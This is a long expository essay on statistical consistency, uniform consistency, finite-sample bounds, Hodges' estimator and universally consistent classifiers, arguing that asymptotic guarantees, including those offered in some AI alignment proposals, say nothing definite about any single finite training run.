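# Why statistical consistency licenses no conclusion about any particular finite training run

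## What "consistent" means and what it leaves out

Statisticians call a method of estimation consistent if its output approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows without limit. In machine learning, the method is a training procedure and the output is a trained model. AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some alignment proposals come with a similar result called an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a system meets a specification if the process that makes it has enough data, computing power or other resources.

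A training run is one execution of training, with a fixed dataset, random seed (the number that determines the computer's random choices), network and stopping step, and it produces one trained model. Consistency is a property of an infinite sequence of runs on ever more data, and consistency alone is compatible with any result in a single run.

Suppose the coin lands heads with an unknown probability $p$, its bias. We toss it $n$ times, count $X$ heads and guess that $p$ equals $X/n$. The recorded tosses are the sample, or dataset. Each toss is an independent draw from the distribution, the chance process that produces heads with probability $p$ and tails otherwise. An estimator is a rule that turns a dataset of any size into a guess at an unknown quantity, such as dividing the number of heads by the number of tosses to guess $p$. A training procedure is also an estimator, although its guess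 may consist of billions of numbers.

No number of tosses settles $p$ for certain. A fair coin gives ten heads in ten tosses about once in a thousand attempts, and the estimate is then 1. What shrinks with more tosses is the probability of a bad miss. For every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, however small,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \Pr\left(\left|\tfrac{X}{n} - p\right| > \varepsilon\right) = 0.$$

This is convergence in probability, and an estimator that converges in probability to the true value is consistent.

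Jacob Bernoulli proved the result for the coin in a book published in 1713, after his death. Seneta (2013) points out in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers* that the theorem was both the first limit theorem of probability and an exact result, with a formula for a number of trials that suffices for a stated accuracy. Bernoulli worked an example with $p = 0.6$, a tolerance of 1/50 and odds of 1000 to 1 against a larger miss. His formula gave about 25,500 trials, according to *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021). A formula that Pafnuty Chebyshev published in 1846 gives 12,242 for the same coin, by Seneta's calculation. The word "consistent" refers only to the limit theorem, which by itself gives neither number.

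### Four claims of rising strength

Much of the trouble with consistency comes down to the order of a few logical symbols. Write $P$ for the distribution, $\theta(P)$ for the quantity of interest, $\hat\theta_n$ for the estimate from $n$ data points, and $\delta$ for the risk of failure that the user will accept, so that 95% confidence means $\delta = 0.05$. The symbol $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there exists". Pointwise consistency over a class $\mathcal P$ of distributions is then the claim

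$$\forall P\in\mathcal P\;\;\forall\varepsilon\;\;\forall\delta\;\;\exists N\;\;\forall n\ge N:\quad \Pr\left(|\hat\theta_n-\theta(P)|>\varepsilon\right)\le\delta.$$

The definition fixes the distribution before the sufficient sample size $N$, so $N$ may depend on the distribution, which is unknown and which people collect data to learn about. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, point out that the error bounds of a merely pointwise consistent procedure depend on the value that the procedure is supposed to find. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) note in *Understanding Machine Learning* that when a consistent method returns a bad result, its user does not know whether the cause is too little data, or how much more data would fix it.

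Uniform consistency moves one symbol:

$$\forall\varepsilon\;\;\forall\delta\;\;\exists N\;\;\forall P\in\mathcal P\;\;\forall n\ge N:\quad \Pr\left(|\hat\theta_n-\theta(P)|>\varepsilon\right)\le\delta.$$

A single $N$ now has to work for the whole class. The coin estimator meets this requirement over all biases from 0 to 1, but averages of other quantities can fail it. Suppose an insurer estimates the mean claim on a type of policy by averaging past claims, and type $k$ pays $k$ dollars with probability $1/k$ and otherwise nothing. The mean claim is one dollar for every type, and the average always converges to it. But if $k$ is a billion, there is a 99.9% chance that the records of a million policies contain no claims, which makes the insurer's estimate zero. More records would help with that type, but the same problem would recur at a larger $k$. If the class also includes a type that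 never pays, so that its mean is zero, no estimator can be uniformly consistent over the class, because a million records with no claims look the same whether the mean is zero or one dollar.

Waudby-Smith, Larsson and Ramdas (2024), in *Distribution-uniform strong laws of large numbers*, proved that the strong law of large numbers (a stricter form of Bernoulli's limit) holds uniformly over a class of distributions if and only if the class is uniformly integrable. Roughly, this means there is a single cutoff such that, for every distribution in the class, values farther than the cutoff from the mean contribute almost nothing to the average deviation. The insurance policies fail this condition even though their average deviation is always below two dollars.

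The same obstacle appears in causal inference, which tries to work out from observational data what would happen if someone intervened. Pointwise consistent algorithms for this exist under two standard assumptions, but Robins and colleagues showed that uniformly consistent ones are impossible when the time order of the variables is unknown. The reason is similar to the insurer's problem. A distribution in which an effect has the hypothesised size can be arbitrarily close to one in which the effect differs by a fixed amount. Zhang and Spirtes recover uniform consistency by assuming that any correlation the causal structure does not force to zero exceeds some constant $\lambda$ in size. The theorem holds for any positive $\lambda$, but $N$ can be enormous when $\lambda$ is tiny, since uniform consistency only requires that $N$ exist.

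Some guarantees are stronger than pointwise consistency but weaker than uniform consistency. *Data derived weak universal compression* (Santhanam, Anantharam and colleagues, 2014) addresses the problem that a user of a consistent estimator may be unable to tell how accurate it is at any sample size. The paper considers a signal, computed from the data alone, that switches on once the estimate is accurate enough. Whatever the distribution, the probability that the signal switches on too early must be below a chosen $\eta$. For data compression, the paper proves that such a signal exists exactly when the class of distributions contains no "deceptive" distribution, meaning one whose close neighbours remain hard to compress however small the neighbourhood. A user can therefore sometimes tell from the sample that it is large enough, but this requires a further theorem about the class.

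A rate of convergence is more informative again. A typical one has the form

$$\forall\delta\;\;\exists C\;\;\forall P\in\mathcal P\;\;\forall n:\quad \Pr\left(|\hat\theta_n-\theta(P)|>\tfrac{C}{\sqrt n}\right)\le\delta.$$

This means that four times the data halves the margin of error. But the margin also depends on $C$, and many proofs show that $C$ exists without giving any way to compute it. A margin of 0.01 takes ten thousand data points if $C$ is 1 and ten billion if $C$ is 1,000. The rates that Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove have a similar limitation. Under stronger conditions on extreme values, the error of an average eventually falls faster than, for example, $n^{-1/3}$, uniformly over the class, but the theorem gives no figure for a particular $n$.

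A finite-sample bound has no "there exists" left in it. For the coin, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 gives

$$\forall p\;\;\forall n\;\;\forall\varepsilon:\quad \Pr\left(\left|\tfrac{X}{n}-p\right|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Everything on the right is a number that the user chose. Setting the right-hand side to at most $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

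For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives $\ln 40 / 0.0002 \approx 18{,}445$ tosses. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases this only to 38,005, while reducing the error to 0.001 at 95% confidence increases it to about 1.84 million. Bernoulli's example from 1713 now needs only 9,503 tosses because Hoeffding's bound is tighter than his. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the inequality to bound the gap between an average and its true value, after remarking that the law of large numbers provides "no information" about that gap at any given finite sample size.

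### Two meanings of "uniform"

Learning theory has a second property with a confusingly similar name, uniform convergence. A hypothesis is a candidate model. Its training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong. Uniform convergence means that these two errors come close to each other for all the hypotheses in a class at once.

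The need for it arises because training picks its hypothesis after seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality covers a hypothesis that somebody fixed beforehand. Toss a thousand fair coins ten times each, and the chance that at least one shows ten heads is about 62%. Anyone who then selects that coin and quotes its record has made no arithmetical mistake, and the coin is still fair. The standard repair is to add up the failure probabilities of all the hypotheses, which for a finite class of size $|H|$ changes the requirement to

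$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a million hypotheses, the number of examples needed rises only from 18,445 to 87,522. For a network with a billion parameters, each stored in 64 bits, the same formula gives about 222 trillion examples, so researchers need other methods to get usable bounds for language models.

Uniform consistency concerns how far one estimator's output lies from the truth under each of many distributions, whereas uniform convergence concerns the gap between training error and true error for every hypothesis in the class, including those that training never selects. The two are easy to confuse because the definition of uniform convergence in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David requires one sample size that works for all distributions as well as all hypotheses. Uniform convergence makes training error a reliable estimate of true error, but it does not make the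 model accurate. If every hypothesis in the class is wrong 40% of the time, the training error will also be close to 40%.

### One dataset out of many

Even 18,445 tosses don't guarantee that a particular estimate is within 0.01 of the coin's bias. Weighted by probability, at least 95% of the possible sequences of that length give an estimate that close, but the person tossing the coin has only one sequence. If its estimate is off by more than 0.01, usually nothing in the sequence shows it.

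Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate this with papayas. On an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty, a learner may happen to taste only bad ones and conclude that all papayas are bad, which is wrong 70% of the time. Their $\delta$ is the probability of drawing such an unrepresentative sample. A finite-sample bound therefore supports the stated degree of confidence in a single run, but not certainty. If a hundred groups each relied once on a bound with $\delta = 0.05$, up to five of them on average could be wrong. The bound also assumes that the examples are independent draws from the distribution that matters, which for a trained model is the situations in which people will use it. Consistency depends on similar assumptions and provides no confidence level at any given sample size.

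### What limit theorems are good for

Lucien Le Cam, who helped build the modern theory of limits in statistics, wrote in a 1986 book that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content" about what happens at any particular $n$ (quoted in Geyer, 2012, *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT or Sample Size Going to Infinity*). He meant this literally. Convergence is a tail property, so changing finitely many terms of a sequence doesn't affect it. Replacing the first ten billion estimates with arbitrary values would leave the limit unchanged, which is why statisticians can construct consistent estimators that are wrong at whatever sample size they choose.

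Le Cam says in the next sentence that limit theorems can only "suggest certain approaches", and that somebody must then check how these perform "on the case at hand". He had tried to state his own results as approximations with explicit errors, but mostly gave up because the bounds he could get were too crude to use. Klaassen similarly writes that statistics ought to be about finite samples because data are always finite, but that the finite problems are usually too hard, so people take limits instead.

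This works well for the coin. The central limit theorem, by which averages come to follow a bell curve, gives an estimate of 9,604 tosses for an error of 0.01 at 95% when the coin is fair, about half of Hoeffding's figure. Because it is a limit theorem, it doesn't guarantee that this many tosses is enough. But a computer can add up the exact probabilities at $n = 9{,}604$, and they come to about 95.1%, which justifies relying on the estimate.

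Geyer recommends simulation as the practical check and gives an example from genetics. With 500 related individuals, the standard large-sample method gave a biased answer that simulation was needed to correct, but with 2,000 individuals the correction made no difference. Statisticians can run this check because they can generate thousands of artificial datasets from their model. A developer who can afford only one large training run can't do this at full scale.

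### Which infinity?

Training also has more than one limit. The number of examples can grow, and so can the number of optimisation steps, the small adjustments by which a training algorithm reduces the error on its examples. A real run reaches neither limit. Theorems about data often assume that optimisation has finished. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, for instance, use uniform convergence to prove that a learner's output is nearly the best hypothesis in its class, but the proof is for a learner that returns the hypothesis with the lowest training error. A network stopped at step 100,000 need not be that hypothesis. Uniform convergence still keeps its training error close to its true error, but both may be well above the lowest error the class allows. Theorems about optimisation typically hold the dataset fixed and establish where the steps lead, which may be a perfect fit to an unrepresentative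 sample.

Geyer questions how data on the school districts of Minnesota could go to infinity when the state has a limited number of them. The statistician Thomas Lumley takes a milder view in the blog post *Nine and sixty ways*. He argues that one dataset fits into many infinite sequences, and that some are more helpful than others but none is more correct. His example is a clinical trial with 1,000 patients, a treatment that multiplies the risk of a bad outcome by 0.7, and a 90% chance of detecting the effect. A theorist can let the trial grow while the effect stays the same, so that the chance of detection approaches 100%, or shrink the effect as the trial grows to keep that chance at 90%. Lumley prefers the shrinking effect because real trials are barely large enough, and an abstraction that omits this fact is a poor guide to them.

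In *Which infinite sequence?*, Lumley looks at theorems with two sample sizes, proved under the assumption that the ratio of the two converges to a constant. This assumption is often harmless, but it may not be when the ratio is itself informative, as the number of babies per delivery is in birth records.

Steps and examples are a pair of this kind. In an invented formula, much simpler than any real training, the error after $t$ steps on $n$ examples is $t/(t+n)$, so more steps raise the error through memorising and more examples lower it. The error goes to 0 if the steps stay fixed while the examples grow, and to 1 if the examples stay fixed while the steps grow. If both grow but remain equal, the error stays at one half. A run of a million steps on a million examples has an error of one half and belongs to a sequence of each kind.

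## Estimators that converge and are wrong at a chosen sample size

A consistent estimator can be wrong at a given sample size whether or not anyone designed it to be.

### The same wrong answer up to ten billion

Take any consistent estimator $\hat\theta_n$, pick a sample size $N$, and define

$$\tilde\theta_n=\begin{cases}42 & \text{if } n\le N,\\ \hat\theta_n & \text{if } n>N.\end{cases}$$

Geyer chose 42 as the estimate for every sample smaller than ten billion. This is wrong for any coin, since a coin's bias lies between 0 and 1.

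To see that $\tilde\theta_n$ is consistent, fix a distribution $P$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a risk $\delta$. Since $\hat\theta_n$ is consistent, there is a sample size $N_0$ from which its error exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. Let $N_1$ be the larger of $N_0$ and $N+1$. From $N_1$ onwards the two estimators are equal on every dataset, so the error of $\tilde\theta_n$ also exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. If $\hat\theta_n$ is uniformly consistent, a single $N_0$ works for every distribution in the class. $N$ doesn't depend on the distribution either, so neither does $N_1$, and $\tilde\theta_n$ is uniformly consistent too.

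For the coin, the altered estimator also satisfies a rate of convergence if the constant is left unspecified. Hoeffding's inequality puts the share of heads within $1.36/\sqrt n$ of the bias with 95% probability. The altered estimate is never more than 42 away from the bias, so up to $N$ it lies within $C/\sqrt n$ if $C = 42\sqrt N$, which is 4.2 million when $N$ is ten billion. After $N$ the original constant is enough. Some constant $C$ therefore exists for both estimators, and the rate distinguishes them only when the constant is specified. With 1.36, the error at 10,000 tosses must be below 0.014 in at least 95% of datasets, and an estimator that always answers 42 fails this in all of them.

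Nobody would use such an estimator. It proves that consistency does not guarantee accuracy at 10,000 tosses, but it gives no reason to expect the estimators people do use to be inaccurate.

### A loss too rare to show up

The sample mean contains no such switch, and it can be just as wrong. Take the earlier insurance policy with a mean claim of one dollar, which pays $m$ dollars with probability $1/m$. Let $m$ be a million and suppose the insurer has records of 10,000 policies. The chance that none of them had a claim is

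$$\left(1-10^{-6}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.01}\approx 0.990,$$

so the insurer's estimate is zero about 99% of the time. In the remaining 1% there is at least one claim, and a single claim already raises the average to 100 dollars. The estimate therefore misses by one dollar or by at least 99, and no dataset of this size brings it any closer. The estimator is still consistent for this policy. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large miss by means of the variance, gives two billion records as enough for an error below ten cents with 95% confidence.

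The same thing happens at every sample size $n$ if $m$ is large enough, since

$$\left(1-\tfrac1m\right)^n\ge 1-\tfrac nm,$$

so with $m = 100n$ the average is zero at least 99% of the time.

The usual margin of error for an average is calculated from the spread of the data, so for 10,000 zeros it is zero. Lecture notes from the University of Chicago work through this problem for the t-test, the standard test of whether a mean is zero. Their example is a quantity that equals $p$ with probability $1-p$ and $-(1-p)$ with probability $p$, so its mean is zero. (Subtracting the insurance claim from one dollar and dividing by $m$ gives this quantity, with $p = 1/m$.) If the rare value never appears in the sample, every observation is the same small positive number, and the test rejects the true hypothesis that the mean is zero. With 10,000 observations and $p$ at about one in a million, this happens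 99% of the time. But for any fixed $p$, the rate of false rejections tends to the 5% that the user chose as the sample grows.

*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves that no better test exists unless the analyst restricts the distributions. The theorem covers any class of distributions in which every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and every mixture of two members is also a member. Over such a class, a test that rejects "the mean is zero" at most 5% of the time when it is true also rejects it at most 5% of the time when it is false, however far the mean is from zero. The test is therefore no more likely to detect a nonzero mean than one that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time.

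The proof uses rare extreme values that a finite sample can miss. Let $P$ be a distribution with mean one million, and let $\beta$ be the probability that the test rejects when the data come from $P$. Let a mixture draw from $P$ with probability $1-1/j$ and from another distribution $H$ with probability $1/j$, where the mean of $H$ is negative enough to make the mixture's mean zero. With probability $(1-1/j)^n$, a sample of size $n$ contains no draw from $H$ and is therefore a sample from $P$. The test therefore rejects under the mixture with probability at least $(1-1/j)^n\beta$. Since the mixture has mean zero, this can't exceed 5%. As $j$ grows with $n$ fixed, $(1-1/j)^n$ tends to one, so $\beta$ can't exceed 5% either.

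Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that a confidence interval that covers the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution in the class must also cover any other number, such as a billion, at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the analyst looks at the data as they arrive and decides when to stop. So the analyst can't use the data to certify, for every distribution in the class, that the estimate is within a dollar of the mean. If that were possible, the estimate plus or minus a dollar would be a short interval with guaranteed coverage, and no such interval exists.

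The class of all distributions with finite variance meets the three conditions. Chebyshev's inequality requires a finite variance, but it gives a numerical bound only when the variance has a known upper limit. Slides from Northwestern University (2021) attribute the problem to the mean's heavy dependence on the tails of the distribution, the rare extreme values about which a sample contains little information.

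A cap on claim size does help. If no claim can exceed 100 dollars, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 18,445 records are enough to keep the error to at most one dollar with 95% confidence. If the cap is a million dollars, the inequality requires 1.84 trillion records. The cap has to come from a source other than the records, such as the wording of the policy. People who test AI systems for rare failures face a similar problem.

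### Hodges' estimator

The insurer's trouble came from an extreme distribution. The next example has ordinary bell-shaped data, and the estimator is uniformly consistent. Joseph Hodges devised it, and it first appeared in Le Cam's doctoral thesis in 1953. Suppose someone takes $n$ independent measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and let $\bar y$ be their average. Hodges' estimator is

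$$\hat\theta_H=\begin{cases}\bar y & \text{if } |\bar y|>n^{-1/4},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The estimator reports the average $\bar y$ unless it is within $n^{-1/4}$ of zero, in which case it reports zero. This threshold shrinks as $n$ grows, so it eventually becomes much smaller than $|\theta|$ for any fixed nonzero $\theta$. But the typical error of $\bar y$, which is $n^{-1/2}$, shrinks faster. If $\theta$ is exactly zero, the probability that the average falls within the threshold therefore tends to one, and when it does, the estimate is exactly right.

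Statisticians compare such estimators by the mean squared error multiplied by $n$. For the sample mean, this equals 1 at every $n$ and every $\theta$. For Hodges' estimator, it tends to 1 at each fixed nonzero $\theta$ and to 0 at $\theta = 0$. The limit for Hodges' estimator is therefore no higher than the sample mean's at any fixed $\theta$ and is lower at zero, a property called superefficiency.

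Now let $n$ be 10,000 and $\theta$ be 0.05. The threshold is 0.1 and the standard error of $\bar y$ is 0.01, so the average must be at least five standard errors too high to clear the threshold. The estimate is zero in all but about three datasets in ten million. Its squared error is then $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, which is 25 times the sample mean's 0.0001.

For quite a long stretch, collecting more data makes the comparison worse. These are the figures for $\theta = 0.05$:

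| Measurements | Threshold | Squared error of Hodges' estimator divided by that of the sample mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 25 |
| 120,000 | 0.054 | 271 |
| 200,000 | 0.047 | 57 |
| 300,000 | 0.043 | 1.0 |

When $\theta = 0.05$, the estimate is zero in more than 97% of datasets at every sample size from 100 to 100,000, while the typical error of the sample mean falls from 0.1 to about 0.003. Somewhere past 120,000 the threshold drops below 0.05, and by 300,000 the two estimators are practically the same. The limit is therefore correct, but someone who stopped at 100,000 measurements would have seen no sign of it. By 300,000 the estimator does badly at a smaller $\theta$ instead. At a true value of half the threshold, the ratio is about $\sqrt n/4$ once $n$ is large, so the worst-case ratio grows without limit and reaches 2,500 at a hundred million measurements.

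All this time Hodges' estimator is uniformly consistent. It differs from the sample mean by at most the threshold, so

$$|\hat\theta_H-\theta|\le|\bar y-\theta|+n^{-1/4},$$

and both terms on the right shrink at a speed that has nothing to do with $\theta$. There is even a finite-sample bound in this. At 10,000 measurements the error is at most 0.12 with 95% confidence, which is true but about six times weaker than the 0.02 that holds for the sample mean. What fails is the uniformity of the efficiency. The error falls like $n^{-1/2}$ at each fixed $\theta$, but Pötscher and Leeb (2007), in *On the Distribution of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, proved that over all $\theta$ at once it falls no faster than the threshold. For Hodges' estimator, halving the worst-case error takes sixteen times the data instead of four.

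Using the pointwise limit to calculate a margin of error causes a worse problem. *Confidence Sets Based on Sparse Estimators Are Necessarily Large* (2007) discusses the interval this produces around Hodges' estimate. As the sample size grows, the interval's coverage reaches the intended level at each fixed $\theta$, but its worst-case coverage tends to zero. In the example above, an interval of 0.02 either side of the estimate should contain the true value 95% of the time, but it almost never does.

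### Choosing a model and then trusting it

Statisticians do something very similar to Hodges' estimator whenever they let the data decide which factors belong in a model. In a regression with many candidate factors, a selection method sets some coefficients to zero and estimates the rest. Here, a sparse method is one that finds the true zeros with probability tending to one. In 2001, Jianqing Fan and Runze Li proposed such a method, SCAD, and showed that with suitable tuning it has what they called the oracle property, meaning that its estimates have the same limiting distribution as they would if the true zeros were known in advance.

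Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, accept the theorem but object to treating it as a virtue of the method. They prove that the worst-case squared error of every sparse estimator, multiplied by $n$, goes to infinity as $n$ grows, whereas for ordinary least squares it stays bounded. A coefficient of size $s/\sqrt n$ is too close to zero to be reliably distinguished from it with $n$ observations. So a method that reports zero with probability approaching one when the true coefficient is zero will also do so here. Its squared error is then $s^2/n$, or $s^2$ after multiplication by $n$, and $s$ can be arbitrarily large.

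Leeb and Pötscher also ran a simulation, repeating Fan and Li's test of SCAD on a model with eight coefficients, five of them exactly zero, while moving those five gradually away from zero. SCAD did well at the original setting, as Fan and Li had found. But with 60 observations, its worst case was about twice as bad as least squares, and with 960 it was about three times as bad. The worst case deteriorated with more data, as the theorem predicts. With Fan and Li's original tuning, which does not satisfy the conditions for sparsity, SCAD was still about twice as bad as least squares over much of the range, but more data no longer made it worse.

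The last result suggests that pursuing the asymptotic property is part of the problem. With a threshold of two standard errors, $2/\sqrt n$, Hodges' estimator wrongly returns a nonzero value about 5% of the time when $\theta$ is zero, no matter how large $n$ is, so it does not consistently choose between "zero" and "not zero". But its worst-case squared error is only about 2.5 times that of the sample mean at every $n$. Raising the threshold to $n^{-1/4}$ drives the 5% error rate to zero as $n$ grows, but makes the worst-case ratio grow without bound. An earlier paper, *Model Selection and Inference* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2005), lists among the field's myths the belief that consistent model selection has no effect on later inference in large samples.

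Leeb and Pötscher nonetheless say that some shrinkage of estimates towards zero usually helps when there are many coefficients and few data. But they argue that the oracle property can't justify it, and they repeat a warning that the statistician Jaroslav Hájek gave in 1971: "Especially misinformative can be those limit results that are not uniform."

### Limits as approximations

Statisticians know all these examples and still use limit theorems, with good reason. Reid (2003), in *Asymptotics and the Theory of Inference*, answers that the old complaint about real samples being finite shows only that an approximation might be inaccurate, which people can check in any application that matters to them. Limit theorems also reveal things that exact calculation tends to obscure. One of her examples is a 1948 result of Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott, who showed that maximum likelihood, the most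 widely used method of estimation, can converge to the wrong answer when the number of unknown quantities grows with the data. This limit theorem gives a clear practical warning, since collecting more data of the same kind won't fix the error.

Clifton (2019), in *The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument*, proposes treating a limit as a scientific model of the finite case, which leaves out details in the hope that they don't matter. For Hodges' estimator, a better model lets $\theta$ shrink as $n$ grows, keeping it at half the threshold $n^{-1/4}$, instead of holding it fixed. Pötscher and Leeb show that the probability of reporting zero then tends to one, which matches what happens at 10,000 measurements with $\theta = 0.05$. In that case the fixed-parameter limit is badly wrong, because it predicts that the estimate will behave like the sample mean. But the better model is still a limit, and an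 estimator that answers 42 up to ten billion measurements and agrees with Hodges' from then on has the same shrinking-parameter limit.

So Reid's defence depends on the check, and Geyer has the most developed account of what a check could be. It starts from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the unknown parameter. Suppose this function is exactly a parabola,

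$$\ell(\theta)=U+Z\theta-\tfrac12K\theta^2,$$

where $U$ and $Z$ depend on the data and $K$ is a positive constant. The maximum likelihood estimate is the top of the parabola, $Z/K$, and it follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance $1/K$. Nothing here goes to infinity, and the data need not be independent. If the log-likelihood is only close to a parabola, with a curvature $K$ that hardly varies, then the estimate is close to normal. On this account a large sample is helpful because it tends to make the log-likelihood more nearly quadratic, and the analyst can look at the actual log-likelihood to see whether it is.

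If a coin lands heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses, the log-likelihood three standard errors above the estimate is 4.502 below its peak, and the matching parabola is 4.500 below. If it lands heads 9 times in 10 tosses, the log-likelihood two standard errors below the estimate is only 1.07 below its peak, while the parabola is 2.00 below. Two standard errors above the estimate would be a probability of heads of 1.09, which is impossible. An analyst can see from these comparisons, without a limit theorem, that the usual margin of error is trustworthy after the 10,000 tosses but not after the ten.

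Geyer also describes a model he studied with Jesper Møller, in which points scattered in space interact with their neighbours. The estimates followed a normal distribution very closely, but the best limit theorems they could find applied only when the interaction was very weak, and in their example it wasn't. He concludes that asymptotic methods often work, but not for the reasons given in the proofs.

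His other check is a parametric bootstrap, which simulates datasets of the actual size from a model fitted to the real data. Its accuracy depends on how long the computer runs, not on $n$. It estimates the size of the error at the actual sample size for a stated parameter value, which the limit theorem does not provide. A single simulated run of 10,000 coin tosses would expose the estimator that always returns 42.

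The failure of Hodges' estimator is harder to detect. When $\theta$ is 0.05 and the estimate is zero, a bootstrap based on that estimate generates its data with $\theta = 0$, the one value where the estimator does extremely well, so the bootstrap makes it look very accurate. Geyer recommends that anyone who doubts the bootstrap run a second round of simulation from the estimates in the first, but in this case those estimates are all zero too. Pötscher and Leeb prove a related general result, that no procedure can estimate the finite-sample distribution of such estimators in any reasonable sense. Simulating over a range of parameter values, which Geyer also allows, does work. A scan from $-0.2$ to $0.2$ would show the factor of 25, though not which value in the range is the true one. The analyst would then know the worst error over the range, which uniform bounds also provide but pointwise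 limits don't.

Both checks also need a correct model. Geyer acknowledges that his theory doesn't help when the analyst has no likelihood, the wrong one, or one with infinitely many parameters. If the insurer with 10,000 records and no claims models a rare million-dollar claim with an unknown probability, the log-likelihood is highest at a probability of zero and falls from there in nearly a straight line. This is nothing like a parabola, so the check correctly gives a warning. If the insurer has never considered such a claim, neither the model nor the simulated datasets will include one, so neither check will warn of it.

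## Classifiers that are correct in the limit for every distribution

Geyer's checks need a correct model of the data. Some learning methods use no such model, and several of them are consistent for every distribution. Even so, for each of these methods and each sample size, there is a distribution on which the method does little better than tossing a coin.

### Stone's theorem

Classification means guessing a label, here 0 or 1, from $d$ measurements, for instance whether a patient is ill from $d$ blood tests. If two patients with identical results can differ in health, even someone who knew the distribution exactly would sometimes guess wrong. The lowest error rate any classifier can reach is the Bayes error, $L^*$. A training procedure for classifiers, called a rule, is universally consistent if its expected error over datasets of size $n$ tends to $L^*$ as $n$ grows, for every distribution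 of measurements and labels. This is pointwise consistency over the largest possible class of distributions.

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new point the label of the closest training example. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.9 wherever the point lies. The best classifier always predicts 1 and is wrong 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong whenever the new label differs from the copied one, which happens with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1 = 18\%$ however much training data there is.

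In 1977 Charles Stone proved that if the $k$ nearest examples vote, and $k$ grows with $n$ so that $k\to\infty$ but $k/n\to0$, as with $k=\sqrt n$, the expected error tends to $L^*$ for every distribution. This was the first proof of universal consistency for any rule, and it stunned the field, according to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi's *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996).

The proof also shows why the required sample size is unknown. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a point at $x$ has label 1. The rule estimates it by the share of 1s among the $k$ neighbours, and this estimate has two sources of error. Noise in the neighbours' labels adds at most $2/\sqrt k$ to the error rate for any distribution, or 6.3 percentage points with 1,000 neighbours. The second source is the distance to the neighbours, since $\eta$ may differ where they lie. To handle this, the proof replaces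 $\eta$ with a continuous function close to it, which hardly changes within some distance $a$. Since $k/n\to0$, the neighbours eventually come within $a$. But $a$ depends on $\eta$, which is unknown, so the proof gives no numerical bound on this part of the error.

Devroye and colleagues explain the surprise with an example. Half the time, $X$ is a random point between 0 and 1, which is irrational with probability one. Otherwise it is a fraction from a list of all the fractions in that range, and the $i$-th on the list comes up with probability $2^{-i}$. The label is 1 for fractions and 0 for the rest. Even the single-nearest-neighbour rule is consistent here, although every interval, however short, contains infinitely many numbers of both types. The first ten fractions make up 99.9% of the fractions drawn, and once they are in the dataset, a repeat lies at distance zero from an example with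 the right label. The dataset also contains few distinct fractions and many random points, so the nearest neighbour of a new random point is usually another random point. With 1,000 examples, the rule errs about 1% of the time.

Stone's theorem requires each data point to be a list of $d$ numbers. In more general spaces, where only a distance between points is available, voting among neighbours can fail to be consistent. *Universal Bayes consistency* (2019) gives a different rule that is consistent in every such space where a universally consistent rule exists.

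More data can make a consistent rule worse before its error converges. Suppose 5% of points are exactly 0 and have label 1, while the rest are random numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 and have label 0. The expected error of the nearest-neighbour rule on this problem tends to zero as training examples are added, but it first rises from 9.5% with one example to 10.4% with two.

### A hard problem for every rule and every sample size

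Devroye (1982) showed in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* that for any rule, any sample size $n$ and any small $\varepsilon$, there is a noiseless distribution ($L^*=0$) on which the rule's expected error is at least $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$.

The proof uses random labels. Take $K$ equally likely points, toss a fair coin for each and write the result down as its permanent label. A table of these labels classifies perfectly. Now draw $n$ examples and one new point. The new point is missing from the dataset with probability $(1-1/K)^n$. Its label then came from a separate coin toss, so the examples contain no information about it, and any rule gets it wrong half the time. Averaged over all the ways in which the coins could have landed, the expected error is therefore at least

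$$\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac1K\right)^n.$$

At least one labelling must give an error at least as large as the average, and that labelling is the hard problem. With $K = 1{,}000{,}000$ points and $n = 100{,}000$ examples, the lower bound on the error is about $\tfrac12e^{-0.1}$, or 45%. For any fixed $n$, the bound approaches one half as $K$ grows.

This bound applies to an average over datasets, but a single training run does no better. Any dataset of 100,000 points omits at least 900,000 of the million, and a rule's answers on those are no better than coin tosses. The trained classifier has an error above 44.8% for more than 99.99% of the combinations of labelling and dataset.

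None of this contradicts Stone's theorem. On a million points, a rule that memorises labels and guesses elsewhere reduces its expected error to 1% after about 3.9 million examples. With that many examples, the same rule still fails on problems with a billion points. Devroye and colleagues state that no classifier is guaranteed to come within 1/4 of the Bayes error for all distributions after 100 million examples.

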